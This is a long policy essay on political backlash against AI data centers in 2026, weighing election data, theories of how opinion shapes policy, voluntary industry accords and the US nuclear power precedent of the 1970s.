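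Much of the gap probably has other causes. In counties that Trump won by at least 20 points in 2024, adjusting for differences between the counties reduced the gap from 2.1 points to 0.75, according to Humans First's analysis in *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box* (Ewan Scott, 2026). Where projects were still proposals, the gap was 1.1 points after similar adjustments. The adjustments covered population, race, past voting and whether a county was urban or rural, but counties that attract data centers may also differ in ways the group did not measure, such as how fast housing costs were rising.

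| Group of counties | Extra shift toward Democrats | Adjusted for other differences? |
|---|---|---|
| All with large data centers | 2.2 points | No |
| Strongly Republican, with large data centers | 2.1 points | No |
| The same | 0.75 points | Yes |
| Strongly Republican, with proposed projects only | 1.1 points | Yes |
| Nine strongly Republican counties on the group's bus tour | 2.2 points | Yes |

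Humans First, which campaigns against data centers, ran a bus tour called the "Data Center Revolt" in September. The nine tour counties showed no similar gap between 2020 and 2024, which makes a long-running trend a less likely explanation. But the group had reason to visit places where residents were already angry, so the figure does not show what the tour achieved or what would happen in a typical county.

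In the strongly Republican counties with large data centers, Republican vote totals fell 1.1 percent more than in comparable counties, while Democratic totals showed no significant change. The simplest explanation is that some Republicans stayed home, but county totals would look the same if some Republicans had switched parties and a similar number of Democrats had not voted. The group describes its results as an association, not proof that data centers caused the shift.

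Counties are also much larger than the areas Stokes studied. An October analysis by The Economist, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Data Centers*, combined polls with data center locations and found that people within 2 kilometers of a site were about six points more likely to support Democrats than people farther away. Six months earlier there had been no difference. This timing is the best evidence so far that data centers themselves changed voters' preferences, since a lasting difference between neighborhoods would have appeared in the spring too. But the analysis used poll responses, not votes, and few people live that close to a data center.

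The two results could reflect the same effect. If one in eight of a county's voters lived within 2 kilometers of a site and the shift there was six points, the countywide shift would be 0.75 points. That share would be high for most rural counties, so either the effect extends beyond 2 kilometers or one of the estimates is too large.

An effect of this size would not explain why Democrats won the House. They won 41 more seats than the 218 they needed, so data centers would have had to decide 42 races. It is less clear whether the effect could explain control of the Senate, where four fewer seats would have left Democrats with 50 and allowed the Republican vice president to break ties.

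Ohio is a good place to look for one of those four. In an August memo sent to AI companies, the National Republican Senatorial Committee described data centers as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", McDowell News reports. Senator Jon Husted lost to Brown in November. The committee knew the race well, but it was also trying to alarm the companies, and it warned that politicians would avoid future data centers if Husted lost. Precinct results near Ohio's proposed data center sites would be better evidence than the memo, though they would still miss any votes that the ads changed elsewhere in the state.

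## When national policy follows opinion, and what companies have conceded

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Five months later, the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Three well-known theories of how public opinion affects policy offer different explanations for why the industry lost the vote and then got much of what it wanted from the White House.

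### The public as a thermostat

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that people ask for more of a policy when the government provides less than they want, and stop asking once it provides enough. In symbols:

R = P* − P

Here *P\** is the level of policy the public prefers, *P* is the actual level, and *R* is the demand for more. Suppose, on an invented scale of strictness, the public wants AI rules at 60 and the existing rules are at 20, so demand is 40. If Congress passes a law that moves the rules to 50, demand falls to 10, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. If an accident then raises the preferred level to 80, demand rises to 30.

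Wlezien tested the idea with surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured net support for more spending by subtracting the "too much" share from the "too little" share. Controlling for changes in Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union, he found that each 1 percent increase in defense appropriations, after inflation, lowered net support for more defense spending by about 2.7 points between 1977 and 1991. The estimate uses only 15 yearly observations, but it barely changed when he left out the two years with the largest increases.

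The response was much weaker for social spending. A 1 percent increase in the combined budget of five programs lowered net support by 0.18 points, and people mostly did not react to the budgets of individual programs. Wlezien's explanation is that the public responds where policy is clear and news about it is easy to find. He and Stuart Soroka later found that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good signal of where policy is heading, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022).

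For AI, the thermostatic model of public opinion predicts strong demand for regulation while the government does little, and weaker demand after it acts. Strong demand does not guarantee that the government will act, because politicians respond only if they expect voters to reward or punish them.

### The influence of the affluent and of organized groups

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They estimated how well three things predicted adoption: support among people with a median income, support among people at the 90th income percentile, and the positions of major interest groups.

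| Predictor | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Support at the median income | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Support at the 90th percentile | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups' positions | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Median earners' support for a policy predicts its adoption well by itself, but adds almost nothing once the model includes the preferences of affluent Americans and the positions of interest groups. Gilens and Page inferred that average citizens get what they want mainly when richer people want it too.

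The model has little information for separating the influence of the two income groups because they usually agree. Their support for the policies has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Bashir (2015) found that in the 185 cases where the groups disagreed, median earners got their way 47 percent of the time. He also simulated data in which average citizens had substantial influence, and reported that the original method still estimated that influence as near zero in over 20 percent of trials. The simulation is weaker evidence than the count, because it discarded about 95 percent of the artificial datasets it generated and those it kept were unrepresentative. Without that filter, and with a continuous measure of policy outcomes instead of a yes-or-no one, near-zero results appear in fewer than 1 percent of trials.

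Peter Enns has disputed the finding for over a decade. He first argued that policy usually ends up about where median earners would want it, even if politicians listen only to the affluent. Gilens's *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* replied that this was not adequate representation, and concluded that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns's *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) answered that this comparison used 5.1 percent of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Those outcomes could still matter a great deal if they included a major tax law.

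His newest objection is to Gilens's practice, in related work, of studying only policies on which income groups differed by more than 10 points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this can hide a real relationship between support and adoption. The selected policies include some that the affluent like more than others do and some that they like less. Greater support can raise the chance of adoption within each set, yet the pattern can vanish when the two are pooled. Enns concludes that the data cannot show which income group's opinion influences policy. When he analyzed the public as a whole, its support predicted adoption at least as well as business groups' positions did.

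The data also provide little information about billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. On AI, the useful comparison is therefore between the public and organized business, rather than between middle-income and well-off households, which Gallup found had similar levels of opposition to data centers.

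### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) studied rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Culpepper summarized its main finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) as "business power goes down as political salience goes up." The commentary *Quiet politics* (2011) explains that when few voters follow an issue, managers can rely on skilled lobbyists and on legislators' and reporters' deference to their expertise. A legislator who knows nothing about takeover law and hears from no constituents has little reason to overrule the companies, but deferring to them becomes risky once voters care.

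Research on lobbying in the United States supports the same conclusion. According to American Affairs, the political scientist Mark Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that it tended to lose unless the public was on its side. Businesses tend to unite on prominent issues, which are also the ones voters notice.

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, reviewed newer studies and judged that lobbying on issues that get little public attention seemed "alive and well" despite the growth of populism.

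| Theory | Prediction for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Demand for regulation falls after the government visibly regulates | Demand stays as high after a major law |
| Influence of the affluent and organized groups | Federal policy follows industry where the public alone disagrees | Industry repeatedly loses to a public without organized allies |
| Quiet politics | Industry loses prominent fights and wins obscure ones | Industry wins while voters are paying close attention |

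### The fight over state AI laws

The Senate's vote to remove the ban on state AI regulation appears consistent with public opinion. In a later AI Policy Institute poll, few people wanted to bar states from regulating AI. But the margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption on principle, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

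The ban also had organized opponents, including 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and child safety groups. Most voters were probably not following the issue. The vote fits the theory of quiet politics less well than it first appears, because the industry lost before AI was a high priority for the public. State officials defending their own powers may have defeated the ban, an explanation compatible with Gilens and Page's emphasis on organized groups.

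The December 2025 order moved the dispute to the courts, where the president did not need senators' votes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt to preempt them since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

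In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years instead of the ten proposed earlier. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. One safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

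The shorter period and the added federal provisions moved the proposal closer to public opinion, though the need for Democratic votes could explain both changes. Many voters would let states act until Congress passes a law, so they might accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules. But they have no settled view on how strong those rules must be or which state laws Congress should override, and many are unsure which level of government should lead.

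Democrats' victory in November changes who will write the next version. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If Congress passes one, pollsters could repeat Annenberg's question on whether the government has done too little, to see whether demand for regulation falls as the thermostat model predicts.

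### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

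Officials met the six companies in early December and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also gives a January date for reviews by company boards.

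An audit can reveal a problem without giving anyone the power to fix it. Public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but federal law requires those audits, and regulators can punish an auditor who does them badly. Under a voluntary accord, a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and the White House's displeasure. That may deter a firm that wants government contracts, but it depends on who is president. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

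Pollsters did not ask about the Accord before it was signed, but in a June poll on the underlying choice, a large majority of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. The Accord includes some of what voters want but does not make it mandatory. The theory of quiet politics does not easily explain this, because AI was in the news every day and the companies still obtained voluntary terms. The theory fits the next stage better. Few voters will follow how the January standards define an adequate internal control, so the companies' expertise should count for more there than it did at the signing.

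### Bills on data centers

Public opinion is clearest on who should pay for grid upgrades. Most Democrats and most Republicans told AP-NORC that data centers should pay for the upgrades they need, and bills in Congress would require them to cover the full cost of their electricity. The White House instead responded to this popular demand as it had with the Accord, by obtaining a voluntary promise from the companies, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

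A national halt on construction, which Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March, has less certain support. Polls differ on whether more people favor or oppose building data centers nationally. People who oppose construction also may not want Congress to forbid it everywhere. For example, a resident of a county that has already banned data centers may not care whether one opens 500 miles away.

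The federal record contains too few decisions to establish which theory is right, and several of those decisions fit more than one theory. It does show that blocking a measure is easier than passing one. Opponents of the ten-year ban needed only to remove a clause from a bill, while supporters of mandatory standards need both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override him. Gilens and Page's data show the same bias toward the status quo. Bashir found that even when at least 80 percent of affluent people favored a change, the government adopted it only 52 percent of the time.

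### What the companies have offered

Companies have responded to opposition with promises about electricity bills, water, taxes and jobs. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, replenish more water than it uses, and not ask towns to reduce its property taxes. Meta ran television advertisements in late 2025 about the jobs a data center had brought to Altoona, Iowa, though such advertisements give residents nothing to enforce.

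| Offer | Does it bind the company? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge on power and grid costs | No | Nobody, unless a regulator puts the terms into a rate or contract |
| Special electricity rate with minimum payments | Yes | The utility and the state utility commission |
| Microsoft's promises on water and local taxes | Not by themselves | A local government, if it writes them into a permit or agreement |
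| Payments to a city in place of taxes | Yes, once both sides sign | The city, in court |
| Safety audits under the White House Accord | No | Nobody directly |

In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved a special rate for the utility AEP Ohio that shows how a promise can become an obligation. A large new data center must pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity it says it will need, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. One that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 must pay for 85. This gives households some protection if the demand never appears, but it doesn't protect them from higher wholesale power prices.

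Companies' promises about water need to be similarly precise. A company can replenish more water than it uses over a year by restoring a wetland in another part of the river basin, while still drawing heavily on a town's wells in August. A daily withdrawal limit in the water service agreement would address the town's problem more directly than an annual total.

Some offers concern the wider gains from AI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent in the company and announced plans to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on resilience to AI's risks. The foundation owns the stake, and although state attorneys general oversee charities, the public cannot vote on how the foundation spends the money. The AI sovereign wealth fund proposed in Congress would go much further, because the public would own its stake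 in the companies.

### Does compensation change minds?

There is little experimental evidence on what would make people accept a data center. The National Security Institute asked about rebates and Climate Power asked about clean energy, but neither randomly assigned people to hear about the same project with or without the offer.

The best-known study of compensation concerns nuclear waste. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee describe a 1993 survey of 305 people in central Switzerland, near a possible site for a waste repository. When the interviewers mentioned no payment, 50.8 percent said they would accept the repository. When they offered every resident a yearly payment from the Swiss parliament, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent. The interviewers then raised the offer for those who had refused, and only one person changed their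 mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many residents had accepted the repository as a civic duty, and that payment turned the duty into a sale. This may apply less to data centers. Switzerland had to store its waste somewhere, but few people feel a duty to accept a building for Amazon, so a payment has less goodwill to destroy. Residents could still see a large payment as a bribe or as a sign that the project is more harmful than the company admits.

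Wind farms are a closer comparison in one respect, because they also bring rent and tax revenue to rural places while sending most of their product elsewhere. Joseph Rand and Ben Hoen's review, *Thirty Years of North American Wind Energy Acceptance Research* (2017), found that local economic effects were strongly correlated with acceptance, and that fairness, participation and trust during planning also influenced it. The correlation could mean that payments win people over, or that developers succeed where people already want the income. Wind power has also been popular nationally, unlike AI data centers.

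Polls that described data centers in different ways give mixed evidence on whether information alone changes support. A more useful experiment would make the same promise about electricity bills to two randomly assigned groups, describing it to one as a company pledge and to the other as a rule that regulators enforce. If distrust of companies is a major reason for the opposition, support should be noticeably higher in the group told about the enforceable rule.

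### Should policy follow the polls?

Supporters of the build-out have a serious argument that national policy should not follow public opinion. If the United States slows down and China does not, Americans may face the risks of advanced AI anyway and have less influence over how people use it. A resident judging a data center near her home has no reason to give that possibility much weight. The benefits are also spread out and may come late. A drug that AI helps discover in 2035 could save patients in every state, but those patients can't know in 2026 that they have a reason to support a data center at a zoning hearing.

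Opinion is also unstable. Opposition to nearby data centers grew rapidly during 2026, while companies plan power plants and buildings that will last for decades. A government that changed its rules after each poll would make investment more expensive without necessarily giving people what they want.

The rivalry with China is a reason to care about the country's total computing capacity, but it doesn't follow that a particular county must accept a data center or that a company should be free to ignore its safety auditor. Anyone who cites the rivalry to oppose a rule needs to show that the rule would slow American developers enough to matter. When Fox News asked voters about the rivalry, they mostly favored caution, though the question didn't include how much of a lead the country might lose.

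If a data center will produce billions of dollars in value, its owner can afford to compensate the neighbors, for example by paying for a substation and accepting a legal limit on its water use. A company that insists on the benefits but refuses to make its promises enforceable leaves its neighbors with the risk that it is wrong.

In Wlezien's model, a well-informed public wants less of something as it gets more of it, so changing opinion is not always a sign of confusion. Rising opposition during a data center construction boom could be such a response, although polls cannot separate it from the effects of campaigns and news coverage. Temporary measures have an advantage where opinion may still change. A one-year pause costs developers money, but a legislature can let it expire more easily than a town can remove a finished data center.

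Polls deserve the most weight when people understand what they are choosing and give similar answers to differently worded questions. Polls on requiring safety standards and on making data centers pay for their own grid connections come close to meeting that test. Polls on a national construction halt and on which state laws Congress should override do not, so legislators have to use their own judgment on those questions and defend it at the next election.

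## Nuclear power: the closest precedent, and what stopped it

In 1973, American utilities ordered 42 nuclear reactors, more than in any other year. In 1975 they ordered four, and after 1978 they placed no orders for at least 25 years. No national law stopped them, and polls in the mid-1970s still found that more people favored new plants than opposed them.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for the AI build-out. Private companies owned most of the plants, which were large and unfamiliar, and some neighbors feared a catastrophe. If public opposition ended orders for new reactors, AI companies have good reason to worry about opposition to data centers, but if the cause was slow demand and high costs, the greater risk may be that the companies' own forecasts are wrong.

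### Promotion and the rush of orders

The federal government promoted nuclear power before most utilities wanted it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed reactors, subsidized early plants, and in 1957 Congress limited their owners' liability for accidents. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, further AEC money in 1962 led utilities to plan large plants in Connecticut and California. One of the California sites, at Malibu, was near an earthquake fault, and the utility eventually abandoned the project.

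Manufacturers took on much of the early risk. Most plants from before 1966 were covered by "turnkey" contracts, in which the manufacturer promises a finished plant at an agreed price (Cohen 1979, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*). Utilities then ordered 49 reactors in 1966 and 1967 and another 108 between 1972 and 1974 (Energy Information Administration, *Annual Energy Review 2003*). The utility paid for any cost overruns on most of these later plants.

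Opposition began in the 1960s, mainly among environmentalists who worried about the warm water that plants released into rivers. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports that concern about radioactive waste came later.

### Orders and opinion side by side

In 1994, the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of polls on nuclear power. Rosa later wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that a large majority supported nuclear power before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, that the public was ambivalent after it, and that a large majority opposed new plants after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

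The table compares this trend with reactor orders. Most of the poll figures come from *Nuclear Power and the Public* (Rankin, Melber and colleagues, 1981), which screened about 230 surveys. The national figure for 1976 comes from HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. The national figure for 1986 comes from an ABC News series that Langer Research (2011) describes, and the local figure for that year comes from Gallup.

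| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Opinion on more plants in the country | Opinion on a plant in the local area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | No figure | 57% for, 25% against |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | No figure | No figure |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | No figure | No figure |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | No figure | 55% for, 32% against |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 48% for, 31% against | No figure |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | No figure | 43% for, 41% against |
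| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 50% for, 32% against in March; 39% for, 44% against two months after the accident | No figure |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | No figure | 28% for, 63% against |
| 1986 | 0 | 2 | 19% for | 23% for, 73% against |

Orders for nuclear reactors collapsed before public opinion turned against nuclear power. They fell by 90 percent between 1973 and 1975, when 55 percent of Americans would still have accepted a plant in their own area. By the end of 1978, utilities had also canceled 53 reactors, more than two-fifths of all they would ever cancel.

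Opposition to local nuclear plants grew throughout the 1970s, but national polls on building more plants showed little of this change. Between 1975 and early 1979, support averaged 51 percent and opposition 30 percent in one long-running series, with no trend in either direction. In October 1978, a Harris poll found that 56 percent of respondents opposed a plant in their community and 35 percent favored one, according to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*.

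The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on March 28, 1979, when a reactor partially melted down. Nobody died, but it frightened people across the country. Rankin and colleagues estimate that national opposition to new plants rose from about 28 percent before the accident to 44 percent during it, and averaged 42 percent over the next two years. Much of the increase came from people who had been undecided. Women turned against nuclear power more sharply than men, and their support recovered less.

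Most of the rise in opposition to nearby plants probably came before the accident. Gallup found 45 percent against a nearby plant in 1976 and 60 percent in April 1979. But when CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated Harris's question shortly after the accident, the answers had barely changed in six months.

Most Americans who opposed new plants still wanted to keep the existing ones open. About three-quarters rejected closing all nuclear plants permanently, even after the accident. Utilities also finished many of the reactors they had started building. The number licensed to operate rose from 70 in 1978 to 112 in 1990, and their output more than doubled.

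### Why utilities stopped ordering

Utilities had ordered reactors to meet demand that never came. Electricity use grew about 7 percent a year in the 1960s. The Energy Information Administration's figures imply growth of only about 2 percent a year between 1973 and 1983, after oil prices jumped and the economy slowed.

That difference compounded over the ten years it took to build a reactor. A utility with 10 gigawatts of demand in 1973 would need nearly 20 gigawatts by 1983 if demand grew 7 percent a year, but only about 12 if it grew 2 percent. The slower growth would have made more than seven large reactors unnecessary, even if no one had protested against them.

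Costs also rose much faster than inflation. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 study by the Energy Information Administration, covers plants begun between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars and including financing, the cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75, or from about $700 million to $3.1 billion for a one-gigawatt reactor. Construction time grew from about eight years to more than eleven.

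The full increase in construction costs cannot explain why orders stopped in 1975, because utilities did not yet know about it. Their estimates at the start of construction were much too low, and the bills for the most expensive plants came in the 1980s. Cost overruns better explain the later cancellations and why no utility placed new orders when the economy recovered.

Interest rates also explain the later period better than the earlier one. According to the Energy Information Administration, in five of the years from 1971 to 1981, inflation was higher than the interest rate utilities paid on money borrowed to build reactors, though they still had to pay that interest before a plant earned anything. Real interest rates were high after 1981, and in 1982 utilities canceled 18 reactors, the most in any year.

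### What opponents contributed

A few determined opponents could delay construction of a plant that most of the country supported. Anyone with an interest in a plant could apply to "intervene" in its licensing case, which meant taking part in the hearings and challenging the application.

In *Nuclear Power*, Cohen and Lichter argued in 1983 that activists, concerned citizens and above all the mass media had taken control of decisions that experts used to make. They considered this a leading reason why no new reactors had been ordered since Three Mile Island. But orders had nearly stopped four years before the accident, so their explanation has to rest on what opponents did before then.

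Linda Cohen's study is the most direct test of that earlier influence. She examined licensing cases for 116 reactors whose owners applied between 1966 and 1974. In her sample, someone intervened in every case that led to a construction permit from 1971 through 1974. She found that intervenors could not force major changes in a plant's design, but some caused long delays, which raised the plant's cost by as much as 10 percent.

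Delays were longest when intervenors challenged the government's rules on severe accidents. Licensing boards refused to consider whether those rules were strict enough, and the government had no agreed way to decide how much risk was acceptable. Cohen concluded that restricting public hearings would not remove the delays, because the disagreement about risk would remain.

Intervening was expensive and easy to do badly. A full challenge to a construction permit cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 1974, a North Carolina group without proper legal advice agreed to a faster type of hearing in its case against Duke Power. It then learned that the terms allowed only evidence that was already accepted fact, so it could not present the journal articles on radiation it had collected.

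On a plant that cost $3,100 per kilowatt, a 10 percent premium would be about $280 per kilowatt, or roughly an eighth of the $2,400 by which costs had risen. So even if every plant had suffered the longest delays, intervention in licensing cases would explain only a small part of the increase.

Comparing contested plants with uncontested ones leaves out the cost of changes that affected every plant. In 1971, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that forced the AEC to review each reactor's environmental effects in detail. Later applicants had to go through this review whether or not anyone challenged them.

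Stricter rules probably did raise costs, but no one can say exactly by how much. About three-quarters of the increase that the Energy Information Administration measured came from using more labor, materials, equipment and land. Safety rules that required thicker walls or extra pumps would have that effect, but so would poor management or design changes during construction. The study did not measure regulation directly, but it found that utilities that managed their own construction built more cheaply, which suggests that some of the extra cost was avoidable under the same rules.

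Some new rules also had causes other than opposition. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and stricter fire protection rules followed. Costs had also begun to climb before opposition was widespread. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, a report from the California Institute of Technology, links the increases before 1970 to bottlenecks among builders and suppliers.

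Local politics still seems to have mattered. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that state and local political conditions in the United States were correlated with the cost and construction time of nuclear plants but not of coal plants. High local wages or bad weather should have affected both kinds of plant. The contrast therefore makes a political explanation more plausible but does not prove it, because nuclear plants were also more complex and easier to disrupt.

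Slower growth in electricity demand is the best explanation for the sudden fall in orders in 1975. Opposition probably did more damage afterward, by making reactors slower and more expensive to finish when utilities already had reason to doubt they needed them.

### Why France kept building

France faced the same jump in oil prices and kept ordering reactors. Political scientists have used such differences between countries to judge how much opponents mattered.

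In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), Herbert Kitschelt compared how open the political systems of France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States were to outsiders, and how well each government could carry out a policy. The American system was open, and power was divided among agencies, courts and states, so opponents had many ways to delay a plant. The French system gave opponents few ways to intervene, and the government was strong enough to keep building despite large protests.

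James Jasper gave protesters less credit in *Nuclear Politics* (1990), which compared France, Sweden and the United States. He argued that public opinion in the three countries was similar in the early 1970s, and that their policies diverged because different people controlled them. French officials who believed in nuclear power could direct a state-owned utility. American utilities answered to investors and state regulators, who cared more about cost.

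Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* covers 18 wealthy countries up to the Chernobyl disaster and supports parts of both accounts. Political institutions, public opinion and conflict among elites all affected what anti-nuclear movements achieved, but how much each mattered depended on what a movement demanded.

France shows that slower growth and expensive oil did not have to end a nuclear program. But comparing it with the United States does not isolate the effect of opposition, because France also had little fuel of its own, a state-owned builder and a few standard designs. The United States still has the open political system that Kitschelt described, and its AI data centers are privately owned, as most of its reactors were.

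### Opponents lost the votes and won the law

In 1976, opponents of nuclear power put restrictions on the ballot and mostly lost. California's Proposition 15 would have restricted both existing and new plants unless owners accepted full liability for accidents and the legislature was satisfied about safety and waste. Voters rejected it in June by about two to one. In November, six more states rejected similar measures: Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington.

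Opponents did better that year with a narrower measure in Missouri, where voters barred utilities from charging customers for a power plant before it began operating. This removed a source of cash during construction, when utilities needed it most.

California restricted new plants anyway. Days before the June vote, the legislature passed a set of laws as a milder alternative to Proposition 15. One barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. No permanent site for used reactor fuel has opened in the United States, so the condition worked as a ban on new plants.

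Utilities challenged the law, arguing that federal law preempted it. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The Court agreed that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety. But states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and what it should cost, and California had argued that reactors without a place for their waste were a bad investment.

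The reasoning matters for data centers because a state's stated purpose can decide whether its law survives. Even if Congress preempted state rules on AI safety, a state might still be able to limit data centers to protect its water supply or electricity customers. That would depend on how Congress wrote the law, which could preempt those limits too.

In 1980, after Three Mile Island, voters were still reluctant to close existing plants. Maine rejected a measure to close its only reactor, and Missouri and South Dakota rejected strict limits. Oregon approved a measure requiring a statewide vote on any new plant and a federal waste site before construction could begin. Rankin and colleagues found that earlier polls had predicted all of these results. In 2026, by contrast, voters favored limits on data centers in almost every local contest. But most of the nuclear measures were statewide, so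 the voters included people who would never live near a plant.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company finished a reactor at Shoreham, New York, but never sold power from it commercially. The company expected to spend about $75 million when it proposed the plant in the 1960s, but the final cost was about $5.5 billion.

After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of each reactor. The Shoreham plant was on Long Island, which was crowded and had few roads out. In February 1983 Suffolk County decided that no evacuation could work and refused to help plan one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county, and the state refused to approve a plan without the county's participation.

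The county could not license or forbid a reactor, but it could stop this one by refusing to provide the local police and roads that the plan depended on. The company tried to use its own employees in place of public officials, and federal regulators eventually changed their rules to allow such a plan. According to the Energy Information Administration, Shoreham received a full-power license in April 1989 but shut down two months later and never restarted.

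The county's refusal had kept a reactor it considered dangerous from operating, and by then the company had agreed to close it. A state authority bought the plant for one dollar and dismantled it, and the state allowed the company a series of rate increases. Shareholders had gone without dividends for several years, but customers, including the county's residents, paid most of the cost through some of the highest electricity rates in the country.

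A refusal at the planning stage would have cost them far less. Shoreham is therefore a warning to governments as well as developers, especially where a utility can recover its losses from customers.

### How support recovered

National support for nuclear power took decades to recover, and did so unevenly. Rosa reports that in March 1999, 60 percent of Americans opposed building more plants and 26 percent were in favor. Since 1994, Gallup has asked a more general question about using nuclear energy to provide electricity. According to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, support reached 62 percent in 2010, fell to 44 percent in 2016 and rose to 61 percent in 2025.

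Gallup attributes the 2016 low point in support to cheap gas, which made nuclear power seem less necessary. This is plausible because perceived need had also mattered after Three Mile Island. In one survey that Rankin and colleagues analyzed, the belief that nuclear power would free the country from Arab oil predicted acceptance of a local plant almost as well as beliefs about safety did.

Support for new plants has grown too. About six in ten adults favor building more, up from 43 percent in 2020, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since Gallup began asking the question in 2013.

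People are still less willing to live near a new plant. In March 2026, Gallup found that 53 percent would oppose one in their area and 45 percent would favor it. Opposition on the same question was as high as 63 percent in 2001 and 2005. It probably peaked higher than that, because 73 percent were opposed on an older version of the question in June 1986, just after Chernobyl. Sixty-seven percent of women are opposed, compared with 38 percent of men.

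An existing plant may be easier to expand. Bisconti Research (2026), which has long worked for the nuclear industry, found that 70 percent of respondents would accept a new small reactor beside one of the plants nearest to them, though some probably lived far from it.

Reactors are still expensive to build, even though public opinion of nuclear power has improved. The two newest at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. AI may now provide the demand for electricity that utilities lacked in 1975. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have joined calls for a large expansion of nuclear power, partly to supply their data centers.

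### What AI shares with nuclear power

| Feature | Nuclear power in the 1970s | AI data centers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Mostly private utilities with regulated rates | Private companies |
| Local siting | Large plants that neighbors could challenge | Large buildings that neighbors can challenge |
| Fear of disaster | Radiation from the plant itself | Harm from AI systems, wherever people use them |
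| Federal license | Every reactor needed one | None for the building |
| Personal use | Customers could not tell which power was nuclear | About half of adults use chatbots |
| Construction time | Eight to more than eleven years | Usually one to three years |
| Choice of site | Near cooling water, usually within reach of the utility's customers | Many regions, if power is available |

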